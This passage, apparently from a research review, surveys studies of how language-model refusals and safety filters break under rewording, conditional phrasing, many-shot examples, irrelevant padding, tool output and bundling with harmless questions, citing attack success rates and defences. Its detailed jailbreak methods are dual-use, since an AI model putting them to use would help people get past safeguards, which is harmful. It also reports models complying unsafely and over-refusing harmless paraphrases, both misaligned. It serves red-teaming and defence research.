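Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested more rewordings per request and found a similar gap between how often models refused individual rewordings and how often they refused every rewording of a request. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each received 25 variants of each of about 65 requests that they had initially refused. They refused about 95% of the variants, but GPT-4o gave at least partial help on some variant of 28% of its requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 32%. Some variants asked only for a high-level description, so they changed the request itself as well as its wording.

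If each variant had the same independent chance of success, about two thirds of the requests to GPT-4o would have had at least one successful variant, so the successes must have clustered on certain requests. The kind of output requested mattered more than the phrasing. Requests for ransom notes succeeded in 16% of variants on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never succeeded.

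### One form that was worst for every model

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result to the paper by Zhou and colleagues, published the same month. The researchers put 100 harmful requests into eight grammatical forms, including commands, statements, questions in three tenses and conditional sentences. They tested 16 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and counted an attack as successful if any of ten answers to a request was unsafe. Conditional sentences had the highest attack success rate for every model, exceeding the rate for plain commands by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B). Larger models were not reliably better, and in three of the eight model families the larger one had the bigger gap.

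The paper traces this to a habit of responding to commands. In post-training data for three open model families, commands made up 59% to 87% of the final sentences the researchers classified as commands or questions. Inside Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, Klerings and colleagues found a direction associated with imperative verbs. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful request in the other forms that it had previously answered, while strengthening random directions did so only 18% of the time. Strengthening the imperative direction also made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it raised refusals without improving the model's judgment.

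The harm signal in the models' activations seemed to persist when the grammar changed. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to activations on commands, and it separated harmful from harmless requests about equally well in every grammatical form. Its accuracy was only around 70%, so this is weak evidence that the models recognised the harm.

A training experiment supports the explanation from data. Klerings and colleagues trained two copies of a Llama base model, one with safety examples phrased only as commands and the other with examples in a mixture of forms. In ten tries per request, the first copy gave at least one unsafe answer to 85% of the conditional requests and none of the commands. The second did so for 8% of the conditional requests and 23% of the commands. The mixture greatly reduced failures on conditional requests but introduced failures on commands.

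### Why the two studies disagree

Sampling more answers per request can widen the gap between commands and conditional sentences without any change in how the model treats either form. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of an unsafe answer on each try and a conditional sentence has a 10% chance. The gap is 9 points after one try but about 55 points after ten, when the chances of at least one unsafe answer are about 10% and 65%. For Gemma-2 2B, Klerings and colleagues report that the conditional form added 60 points with ten sampled answers but 24 with a single answer at temperature 0, the setting that Zhou and colleagues used. More than half of the 60-point effect in that model therefore comes from repeated sampling and the higher temperature, which these figures don't separate.

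The remaining 24 points are still far more than the largest increase from any single form in the other study, which was 5.9 points. The choice of forms explains some of the gap, since a translated command is usually still a command. But the studies overlap on one form, since the indirect or hypothetical question resembles the conditional sentence. The question form lowered unsafe compliance in three of the five models, from 18.9% to 6.8% in DeepSeek-V3, and raised it by less than a point in the other two.

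A difference in what counts as failure may explain part of that conflict. Four of the five models in Zhou and colleagues' test refused the indirect question less often than the original, but two of those four, the Gemini models, gave less usable help, perhaps because they answered in general terms. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it contained something a person could act on, while Klerings and colleagues used an open classifier that flags harmful compliance and may count vaguer answers. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. Across eight attacks and three models, Nguyen and colleagues got an average of 68% by looking for missing refusal phrases and 27% from a judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was.

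The two studies also have no models in common. One tested mainly commercial systems, and the other tested open models whose developers may have done less safety training. This difference seems the most likely source of any remaining gap, but confirming it would require running both sets of forms on both sets of models, with the same judge and number of samples. Despite the disagreement, both results imply that a score from plain commands is too optimistic, and a developer who tested several forms with several samples would have caught the failures in either study.

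### Harmless paraphrases and filters

A model may refuse one phrasing of a harmless prompt and accept others close to it. Anonto and colleagues also measured this in other models, using the contradiction score from their comparison of Mistral and Qwen. Llama 2 13B refused 62% of their harmless prompts, and half of those refusals counted as severe contradictions of its acceptance of similar prompts. OpenAI's o3 refused 8%, and 30% of those refusals were severe contradictions. GPT-4o-mini refused 4%, and 6% of those refusals were severe contradictions.

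Contradictions were less common when the wording sounded risky. For one model, about 28% of refusals in the riskiest-sounding group were severe contradictions, compared with 59% among close paraphrases that sounded safe. A refusal triggered by alarming words is at least consistent with how the model treats similar words elsewhere. However, the score compares a refused prompt with the nearest accepted prompts in the whole collection, which may come from a different request. It also measures differences in processing, not how often a paraphrase reverses a refusal.

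Filters have the same problem, and strict invariance is easier to defend for them because a filter that checks a model's answer is supposed to judge the content, and rewording the answer adds no information about the user. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased answers and scored them with six open filters on a safety scale from 0 to 1. One filter gave a plain refusal 0.98 (safe) and another refusal with much the same meaning 0.41 (unsafe).

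At least one paraphrase reversed the label for less than 1% of the answers that a filter had confidently labelled safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently labelled unsafe, depending on the filter. A change from unsafe to safe is the more dangerous one if the first label was right, but some of the first labels may have been false alarms that rewording corrected. Several of the percentages are round numbers like 50, 60 and 75, which suggests that few answers were in the unsafe group. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some may have changed it.

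Pinneri and Louizos then trained the filters to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score, which cut the average flip rate by 45% to 81%. Recalibrating the scores also helped. When they used the plain average as the common score, the filters became very consistent but less accurate, because they drifted towards calling everything safe. A target that usually leaned towards the less safe scores avoided this and slightly raised accuracy for most of the filters.

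## Repeated examples of compliance in the prompt

A prompt can include example questions with answers, called *shots*, before the request itself. Language models can pick up patterns from shots without any change to their weights, which is called *in-context learning*. For example, a model shown a few English words with their French translations will translate the next English word. The same ability can weaken refusals. If the shots show an assistant helping with harmful requests, a model may help with a harmful request that it would have refused without them.

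### Hundreds of harmful examples

During 2023, models' *context windows*, the amount of text they can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, tested how this affected refusals. Each prompt contained a made-up conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by a new harmful request. With five examples, Claude 2.0 gave no harmful answers. With 256, it gave them consistently, and the rate was still rising at about 70,000 tokens.

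Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B were all complying by around 128 examples, but that comparison used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, whose answers are not dangerous. On 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, 128 examples produced an attack success rate of 31% on Claude 2.0. The best technique in HarmBench's own tests of that model had reached 2%.

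The examples didn't have to match the request, but they had to be varied. Examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception. Examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception, though in most other categories the mismatch made the prompts less effective. This suggests the model was learning something general about how the assistant in the conversation behaves.

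### The power law

To see how the effect grows, Anil and colleagues measured the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a given harmful answer, averaged over many requests. A lower loss means a more likely answer. Researchers can measure it even when the answer is too unlikely to turn up in any sample. With *n* examples, the loss roughly followed

loss = C · n^(−α).

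*C* is the loss with one example, and α sets how fast further examples reduce it. On a chart with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line whose height depends on *C* and whose steepness depends on α. (The full formula adds a constant that the loss never falls below. Safety training did not noticeably change it.)

Ordinary safety training raised *C* but did not reduce α. Suppose α is 0.5, *C* is 8, and the harmful answer is a single word. With one example, the answer has a probability of e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. It takes 8² = 64 examples to bring the loss down to 1, which is a probability of about 37%. If safety training doubles *C* to 16, the probability with one example falls to about 1 in 9 million, but four times as many examples (16² = 256) still bring the loss down to 1.

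Reaching a loss *L* takes (C/L)^(1/α) examples. Halving α to 0.25 while leaving *C* at 8 would raise the number from 64 to 4,096, so flattening the slope increases the number of examples needed much more than raising the starting point does. The formula doesn't give success rates for long answers, because any exact paragraph is very improbable. The losses on the paper's harmful requests were in the hundreds, so they show how quickly examples help but not how many requests succeed.

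A simplified model in the paper also gives α = 0.5. In this model, one part of the network averages what the examples have in common, and each example adds some detail of its own. These details average out in proportion to 1/√n, which gives α = 0.5. If the examples are all identical, there are no differences to average out, and the remaining influence of the start of the prompt fades in proportion to 1/n, which gives α = 1. The paper left testing whether real networks do this to later work.

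Anil and colleagues also trained models specifically to resist these prompts, using up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless answer. When they tested with up to 30 examples, *C* had again risen and α had barely changed.

### What examples should be allowed to teach

The loss followed the same kind of curve on six ordinary test sets covering logic, trivia and common sense. If the same mechanism produces both effects, developers may find it hard to remove one and keep the other. Under strict invariance, examples could not affect the response, which would eliminate in-context learning. A company could no longer show a model ten product descriptions and get an eleventh in the same style.

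A narrower requirement is that examples may teach the format and the task, but not what is permitted. If *E* is a set of examples and *x* a harmful request,

if R(x) = 1, then R(E, x) = 1.

If the examples are in French or laid out as table rows, the model can write its refusal that way too. Adding examples doesn't change what the user is asking for or make the answer less dangerous. But a hundred invented dialogues about crimes suggest that the sender may not have good intentions, which is a reason for more caution.

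Examples can also determine what the request is. If a prompt gives fifty messages labelled "threat" or "not a threat" and ends with an unlabelled threatening message, the model should label that message. The canonical prompt should then include the instruction "label this message", not just the message. A series of answered harmful questions also sets a task, but that task is "answer this harmful question too", which the model should refuse.

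### Learning the format without the permission

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) provides evidence that models can copy the format of examples without treating them as permission to comply. Dai and Patel gave four open models 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples, in which every answer began with the same phrase, and then made a harmful request. When the phrase was "Answer:", Llama 3.1-8B used it in 87% of its refusals. When the phrase was a promise to help, Llama still began 52% of its refusals with it, so a tester who looked only at the opening words would have mistaken those refusals for compliance.

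Gemma 4 31B came closer to the reverse of the narrower requirement, picking up compliance from the examples more readily than format. It used the promise in 52% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals.

The same study tested whether models learn a general rule that the assistant always complies. If they did, harmless examples would weaken refusals as much as harmful ones. When the total number of examples was held fixed, at values from 4 to 128, Llama, Gemma and OLMo-3.1-32B generally complied more as the share of harmful examples rose. Adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones lowered compliance in Llama and Gemma and had no clear effect on OLMo. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, became very slightly more compliant, but its compliance stayed low even with 128 examples.

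An earlier version of OLMo, trained only to imitate good answers, became more willing to help with harmful requests after seeing harmless examples of compliance. That effect disappeared after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but harmful examples still made the model more willing to help. So a standard stage of training may already prevent harmless examples from having this effect, at least in this model.

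### Content or length

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, concluded almost the opposite, that the length of the prompt matters and the content of the examples hardly does. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The attack success rate depended mainly on the prompt's length, whether they filled it with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. In the Llama models, harmless examples, a single harmless example repeated many times, and even meaningless filler text worked as well as harmful examples or better.

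But most of these tests also opened with a malicious instruction. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The experiments may therefore show that long prompts make models more likely to obey a bad instruction, rather than that models learn from the examples. Dai and Patel used no malicious instruction, fixed the number of examples, and capped the length of each. The content of the examples still made a large difference, including in Llama 3.1-8B, which belongs to one of the model families that Kim and colleagues tested.

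The power law doesn't show whether the examples' content or the prompt's length weakens refusals, because prompts get longer as examples accumulate. The examples about discrimination failed while the same number of varied examples succeeded, which is better evidence that content matters. Length probably weakens refusals in some models, and harmful examples weaken them further.

Kim and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1-8B before its instruction training. That version resisted harmless examples well, but instruction training made the model more vulnerable to them and less vulnerable to harmful ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot prompts, so the model may have learned to resist prompts full of harmful questions without learning to judge the last request separately from the examples before it.

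### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, had more success with targeted training than Anil and colleagues. They retrained Llama 3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained up to 49 answers to harmful questions and ended with a refusal, or contained up to 65 insulting replies and ended with a polite one. In half of these, they replaced the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's with invented ones, as an attacker would have to if the model's host stripped out the real markers. They added ordinary conversations and number puzzles that a model can solve only by learning from examples.

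With 48 examples in the prompt, two judge models rated about 55% of the original model's answers to one set of harmful requests as appropriate. After retraining, the share was 98%. On the insults, it rose from about 4% to 98%. After retraining, the loss no longer fell as the number of examples grew on three of the four test sets, and it fell more slowly than before on the fourth.

The retrained model could still learn in context, doing as well as the original on a task that it could learn only from examples. It also refused fewer harmless prompts. It did worse only in long ordinary conversations, where the judges preferred the original model's answer 53% of the time and the retrained model's about 20%.

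Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented markers for their better result, but the number of examples may matter as much. They tested with up to 48 examples, which is within the range they trained on, while Anil and colleagues tested with three times as many as they had trained on. For the test set where the loss kept falling, Ackerman and Panickssery project that failures would begin at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Their prompts had at most 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models at 128,000, so users can reach the untested lengths.

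### One refusal at the end

Adding text to the prompt takes fewer resources than retraining the model. Anil and colleagues tested this approach on Claude 2.0 with prompts containing 205 harmful examples. Placing 20 refused questions before the examples lowered the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%, while placing a short warning before the examples and another after the request lowered it to 2%.

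Position probably explains much of that difference. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal. On Llama 3.1-8B, the attack success rate on HarmBench requests was 63.5% without the example, 58% with it at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the user's request. Dai and Patel likewise found that harmful examples had the most influence when they came last. In Gemma, moving them from the start to the end raised compliance by about 35 percentage points.

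SafeEnd kept rates at or below about 4% on all four models in that test as the number of harmful examples grew from 32 to 256. The gains were smaller on models that were already fairly resistant, such as GPT-4o (from 10.2% to 4.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 10.5% to 4.2%). Over-refusal barely changed, with Llama refusing 9.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 9.0%. The paper gives inconsistent example counts for some of the undefended rates. All the tested attacks also predate SafeEnd, so a user who knows about the closing refusal might find a way around it.

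Chen and colleagues explain many-shot prompts as a kind of temporary training, in which each harmful example shifts the model's activations roughly as a small training step on that example would. As the number of examples rose from 1 to 16, the activations for the same harmful request moved steadily from the region of harmful prompts to the region of harmless ones. They measured activations at the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. The shift may therefore reflect a weaker refusal signal while the harm judgment stays intact.

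The remedy, a closing refusal, also can't work by pulling the request's activations back, as they say it does. These models process text from left to right, so an example placed after the request can't change how the model has already represented it. The refusal must act on later tokens, around where the answer begins.

### Differences among newer models

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several models from 2026 for a related effect. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports in the prompt and then asked unrelated, harmless questions. The study measures whether recklessness spreads to other topics, not whether models refuse harmful requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as example answers to continue than when it appeared as documents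 to consult. Grok 4.1 showed an 11-point gap for financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect.

In Gemini, the gap for financial advice was largest with two to eight examples and shrank with more, because refusals became more common. This is the reverse of the 2024 pattern. Developers may now train models to resist long runs of harmful examples, which would leave them more vulnerable to short ones.

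The same text can thus serve as information or as a pattern to follow. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue in the style of the financial documents, its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 68%. The same kind of instruction had no such effect with safe advice of matching length, so neither length nor the instruction alone was responsible. In another test, Gemini gave misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time when prompts urged it to follow the reckless advice. Adding a system message with instructions to treat the advice as untrusted evidence reduced the rate to zero in all four versions of the test. System messages carry the developer's instructions and take priority over the user's. To use this remedy, a developer has to know which part of the prompt is evidence, which is harder when a user types the examples and the request as one message.

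## Padding with irrelevant text

Harmful examples at least have something to do with the request that follows them. Meaningless filler, which worked as well in some of Kim and colleagues' prompts, does not. If *P* is text with no bearing on a request *x*, the requirement is

R(P, x) = R(x, P) = R(x),

however long *P* is and wherever it stands. This is the easiest requirement to defend. A reader can still find the request, the answer is just as useful, and a chapter of a novel gives no evidence about why the sender is asking. The nearest thing to an exception is a prompt stuffed with random characters, which might justify slightly more caution, as a cipher might.

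Padding also builds up unintentionally. An agent that has worked for an hour has usually read web pages, files and error messages, and much of that is irrelevant to the next instruction.

### Up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded tasks from AgentHarm, a public test in which agents use simulated tools such as a search engine or a social media account. The test has 44 harmful tasks in categories such as fraud and disinformation, along with harmless tasks for comparison. The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that any failures would come from the padding. They used four kinds:

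- random tokens
- passages of fiction
- encyclopedia articles and textbook passages related to the category of harm
- descriptions of other tasks, harmful and harmless, with an instruction to ignore them

Only the random tokens and the fiction strictly test the requirement, because an article on propaganda is somewhat relevant to a disinformation task, and a list of other harmful tasks is evidence about the sender.

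The main results come from random tokens placed after the task. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of padding. Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, refused less often with padding, but the paper gives two figures for the drop. According to the abstract, refusals fell from about 80% to about 10%, but according to the results section, the rate at 200,000 tokens was half the original, which would be about 40%. It is safer to conclude only that refusals fell by at least half.

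The other two models changed less. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then much more often near its limit of 128,000.

### Three explanations and a control

Padding can change a refusal rate in three ways: the model may fail to pick the request out of the surrounding text, it may find the request but judge it differently, or it may lose the ability to carry out any task. Refusal rates alone therefore don't show that padding made GPT-4.1-nano safer or Grok more dangerous. Testing the model on harmless tasks with the same padding helps to separate the three causes, as does asking it to repeat the request.

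| Effect of the padding | Harmless tasks | Harmful tasks | Repeating the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses the request | Fail | Neither refusal nor help | Fails |
| The model judges it differently | Succeed | Refusals change, and so does the amount of usable help | Succeeds |
| The model has lost the ability to do tasks | Fail | Little usable help, whatever the refusal rate | May still succeed |

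GPT-4.1-nano's score on the harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens, so the padding impaired its general abilities as well as changing its refusals. Some of the new refusals may be due to confusion, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered them. At 800,000 tokens the model refused less often than at 200,000, although its abilities had declined further.

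Grok's score on harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000. Whichever refusal figure is right, the model could no longer do the tasks it had stopped refusing, so unsafe compliance did not rise as much as refusals fell. Refusals had started to decline after only 5,000 tokens, well before the collapse. The model's judgment may have changed at those shorter lengths, but its harmful-task scores stayed close to those without padding.

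DeepSeek-V3.1 is a more plausible case of changed judgment. It lost only about 10 points on harmless tasks, while its score on harmful tasks rose slightly and it refused slightly less often. The effect is small for a test with so few tasks.

The refusal counts have other weaknesses. GPT-4.1-nano judged refusals for three of the four models, including itself, and some refusals may have come from filters run by the companies that host the models. A few refusals came only after the agent had called a tool, when it may have done part of the harmful task. The share of these late refusals grew with padding, especially in Grok, but a plain count doesn't distinguish them from immediate refusals.

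### Seeing the text and still failing

When a model fails a harmless task, the failure alone doesn't show whether it missed the request or lost the ability to act on it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the two by asking models both to repeat and to solve ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They put filler between the facts and the question. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1-8B could still repeat 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

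Even blank filler could lower accuracy. With 30,000 spaces in place of text, Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on the multiple-choice problems, though GPT-4o lost only one. In another experiment, the researchers blocked the model's *attention* to the filler (attention is how a network weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one). Accuracy still dropped by a similar amount, so the distance between the facts and the question was enough to lower it.

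These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Distance would also explain why padding placed after the task damaged performance more than padding placed before it in Hadeliya and colleagues' test, because padding after the task separates the instruction from the point where the model starts to act.

### Dilution and length in filters

Padding is simpler to study in filters, because their only task is to judge. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 15 filters, counting strict and loose settings separately. They surrounded harmful passages with harmless Wikipedia text. On average, the filters caught 76.0% of the harmful passages at a total length of 256 words and 25.1% at 32,768 words.

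Padding makes an input longer and also makes the harmful passage a smaller share of it. To separate these effects, the researchers also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage. Detection then fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, so length alone lowered it by about 18 points, compared with about 51 for length and dilution together.

The filters labelled harmless passages as safe about as often as before, but a filter that labels everything safe would also get every harmless passage right. From 16,384 words onward, Google's ShieldGemma labelled every passage safe, including all the harmful ones. The repeated copies are a better control than the harmless passages, because they show that most filters can still recognise harm in an input of that length. The filters also varied a great deal, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%.

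Attention measurements in six of the filters fit this account. As the input grew 128-fold, the share of attention on the harmful passage at the point of decision fell three- to fivefold. The passage still received more attention than its length alone would predict, but too little for reliable detection. In inputs of 8,192 words or more, hiding everything except the harmful passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Hiding the passage and keeping an equal amount of random filler lowered detection to 24.0%, so shortening the input helps only if the harmful part is kept.

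A harmful passage's position also affects whether filters catch it, although under the requirement it shouldn't. Filters caught passages at the start or end of a prompt more often than those in the middle, by 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384 words.

The simplest remedy is to cut the input into pieces, run the filter on each and flag the whole input if the filter flags any piece. Using 256-word pieces raised a combined score for catching harm and avoiding false alarms from 40 to 78 on the longest inputs. But false alarms add up. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently, it will flag about 72% of harmless inputs that contain 128 pieces. The main test probably understates this problem, because the researchers had removed any Wikipedia passage that a set of filters flagged. Still, choosing the piece size by input length also improved the combined score, by 12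 to 24 points, when the filler was real conversations, code or Chinese text.

### Tool output and restating the request

Agents create some of their own padding when they use tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful questions about images, with and without tools for zooming in, tagging objects, reading text and running code. With tools, every model's rate of failing to refuse rose on all three test sets, by an average of 5.7 percentage points, or 17.7% in relative terms. The rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo.

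On one test set of about 4,000 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped refusing 228 that it had refused without tools and started refusing 96 that it had answered without them. Some of these flips may be noise, since the study doesn't measure a noise floor, but noise alone wouldn't explain the imbalance.

Takehi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to *context dilution*, in which accumulating tool output makes the original request less prominent. Among questions that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no tool calls and rose with one, two, and three or more calls. But a model that decides to refuse has little reason to call another tool, so the number of calls may partly result from the decision rather than cause it.

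Restating the request is a more direct test. When a model that had used tools produced its final answer, the researchers discarded it, showed the model the original question and image again, and asked for a new answer without mentioning safety. Refusal failures fell by 7.6% on average. The paper doesn't specify whether that is a relative change or percentage points. A relative fall would be about 2.9 points, roughly half of the increase in failures from tool use, whereas 7.6 points would more than reverse that increase. The conclusion describes the remedy as partial, which suggests the fall was relative.

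Restating the question also gives the model a second chance to decide. A further control that asks for a new answer without repeating the question would show how much of the gain comes from that. The result still fits what happened in many-shot prompts, where a refusal placed at the end had far more influence than one at the start.

Dilution explains another of the study's experiments less well. The researchers gave models a zoom tool that returned the original image. If irrelevant material were crowding out the request, another copy of part of that request should have caused fewer failures than a cropped detail, but the failure rates were almost identical, at 34.0% and 34.2%. Calling a tool seems to matter more than what it returns, so the models may be switching to reporting what they find. Even among successful refusals, 52% of answers began by describing the image when the models had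 tools, compared with about 19% when they didn't. Pan and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since an agent layout cut refusals before any tool had returned anything.

Lost ability probably doesn't explain this result, because a few tool results are far shorter than 100,000 tokens. However, the study has no harmless control tasks to confirm this.

### Long documents and conversations

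Most long inputs contain text that bears on the request, so tests built from them can't show whether a model ignores irrelevant text. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 risky instructions with documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words. GPT-4o responded safely to 73.7% of the instructions alone and 40.4% with the documents. The rate fell from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

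Part of each drop comes from the scoring. A model passed a long case only if it responded safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after. If each placement had an independent 70% chance of a safe response, only 49% of cases would pass, even if the documents had no effect.

Lu and colleagues also compared documents on the same subject with unrelated documents and random words of equal length. All four models tested, which date from 2024, were least safe with the related documents, though the difference was small for the Llama models. The Llama models kept getting less safe as more closely related text was added. GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and changed little after that, so for GPT-4o the content seems to have mattered more than the length. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) uses a more controlled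 design, which tests harmful requests in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens and varies only the amount of background text.

Training may help. *LongSafety* (2024), a separate project with the same name, found that safety training on long inputs made models safer without making them worse at general tasks. The gains partly carried over to other tasks and input lengths.

Conversations raise a similar problem. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models gave fewer safe responses as hostile conversations went on, and Gemma 4 26B's share of safe responses fell to 15%. In conversations with gpt-oss-20b, the user's messages generally became milder while the model's answers became less safe. But earlier harmful requests and concessions were still in the context, and a mild message can continue a harmful project, so the paper doesn't attribute the decline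 to accumulated context alone.

Developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include tests of this second kind. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model handled multi-turn tests about as well as Mythos 5, and its card for Claude Opus 5 also covers single-turn and multi-turn harmful requests. A good multi-turn score is evidence that a model can keep track of a harmful aim through a conversation, but only weak evidence about how it would treat the same request after 100,000 tokens of unrelated files.

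## Reordering and mixing with harmless material

Many prompts combine material that, unlike padding, the user needs, such as several questions, a set of documents to compare, or the earlier turns of a conversation. A user can rearrange this material or mix a harmful request into it.

Some material, such as a set of unrelated questions or independent documents, means the same in any order. The steps of a procedure and the turns of a conversation usually can't be reordered without changing the meaning. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a large request, such as ranking every airline and calling the ranking objectively correct, with a small one, naming a single airline as a matter of opinion. A user who makes the small request second is backing down, while one who makes it first is escalating, so a model can reasonably treat the two conversations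 differently.

The invariance requirement therefore covers only independent parts, meaning parts that don't refer to each other or serve a common aim. Let *B* be a bundle of independent questions q₁ to qₙ, and let rᵢ(B) be 1 if the model refuses question *i* when it receives the whole bundle. The requirement is

rᵢ(B) = R(qᵢ) for every i.

When a prompt bundles several questions, neither their order nor the other questions may affect whether the model answers a given one. The model must keep refusing the harmful question and answering the harmless ones. The one exception is that a harmful question is evidence about the sender, so it might justify more caution about a borderline question beside it, though not about an arithmetic problem.

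### Shuffled words and moved questions

Shuffling the words of a sentence is a borderline case because word order carries meaning in English, but a reader can often work out the original. When that is possible, the judgment should stay the same. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency*, shuffled requests about illegal activity and gave them to four models that accept text and images. A judge model scored each answer against the original request from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). The average score rose from 2.48 to 3.32 for LLaVA-NEXT and from 1.65 to 3.38 for InternVL-2, both open models. It also rose for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cutting the accompanying image into four blocks and shuffling the blocks raised the scores by 0.52 to 1.21 points. The models evidently still understood many of the shuffled requests, but their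 safeguards worked less well.

The text comparison is uneven because each shuffled score is the highest of three tries. Three independent tries at the original wording could raise LLaVA-NEXT's average from 2.48 to as much as 4.0, so repetition alone could explain its increase. Repetition could raise InternVL-2's average from 1.65 only to about 2.65, so shuffling probably did affect that model. Replacing or deleting words also raised the scores, though by less. All four models date from 2024.

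Moving whole questions is a cleaner test of order. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) put one harmful question at different positions in a bundle of seven. For Llama 3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 41% when the harmful question came first and 5% when it came last. Moving the question from first to last also lowered the rate from 37% to 3% for Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, and from 51% to 33% for GPT-5.3. All three models therefore violate the requirement. The last question is closest to where the answer begins, and this closeness also seemed to affect refusals in many-shot prompts.

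Position mattered much less when Fu, Shahgir and colleagues placed pieces of a harmful request in four different regions of a long document (*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*). GPT-oss-120b's responses were about equally safe wherever the pieces were, but a neutral question always came between the document and the answer.

### One harmful question among harmless ones

Companies sometimes bundle questions to save money, because the model then processes any shared instructions only once. Kim and colleagues tested six models on 100 harmful questions, first alone and then each in a bundle with 11 school mathematics problems. The models complied unsafely at most 2% of the time when the questions were asked alone. In bundles, the rate was 52% for GPT-5.3, 53% for Gemini 3 Flash, 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 55% and 82% for three small open models. The tests of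 the commercial models date from April 2026, so their successors may do better.

The bundles also came with instructions that discouraged refusals. With a single question, the same instructions produced rates of only 1% to 3% in the four models tested, so they can't explain the result alone. But the paper doesn't report results for bundles without those instructions. The failure may require both the bundling and the instructions, and the figures don't show how often a model would answer a harmful question in an ordinary list.

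Length doesn't seem to be the cause. Padding the 12-question bundles with irrelevant text, from 936 tokens to 4,000, lowered Qwen3-8B's rate only from 82% to 79%. Adding more harmful questions made models safer. When two of the 12 questions were harmful, GPT-5.3's rate fell from 52% to 9%, and with three it fell to zero. The models seem to react to how harmful the prompt is overall, when they should judge each question.

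Measurements inside Llama 3.1-8B support this. A simple classifier that read the activations at the end of the harmful question gave a 91% probability of harm. A second classifier, which read them at the end of the whole prompt, gave 85% for bundles of two questions and 17% for bundles of ten. This suggests that the model detects the harm where it occurs, but that the signal is weak by the time it starts to answer. The second result is harder to interpret because the classifier was trained on single requests, and a prompt that is nine-tenths arithmetic is mostly harmless. The low score for bundles of ten may only reflect that mixture.

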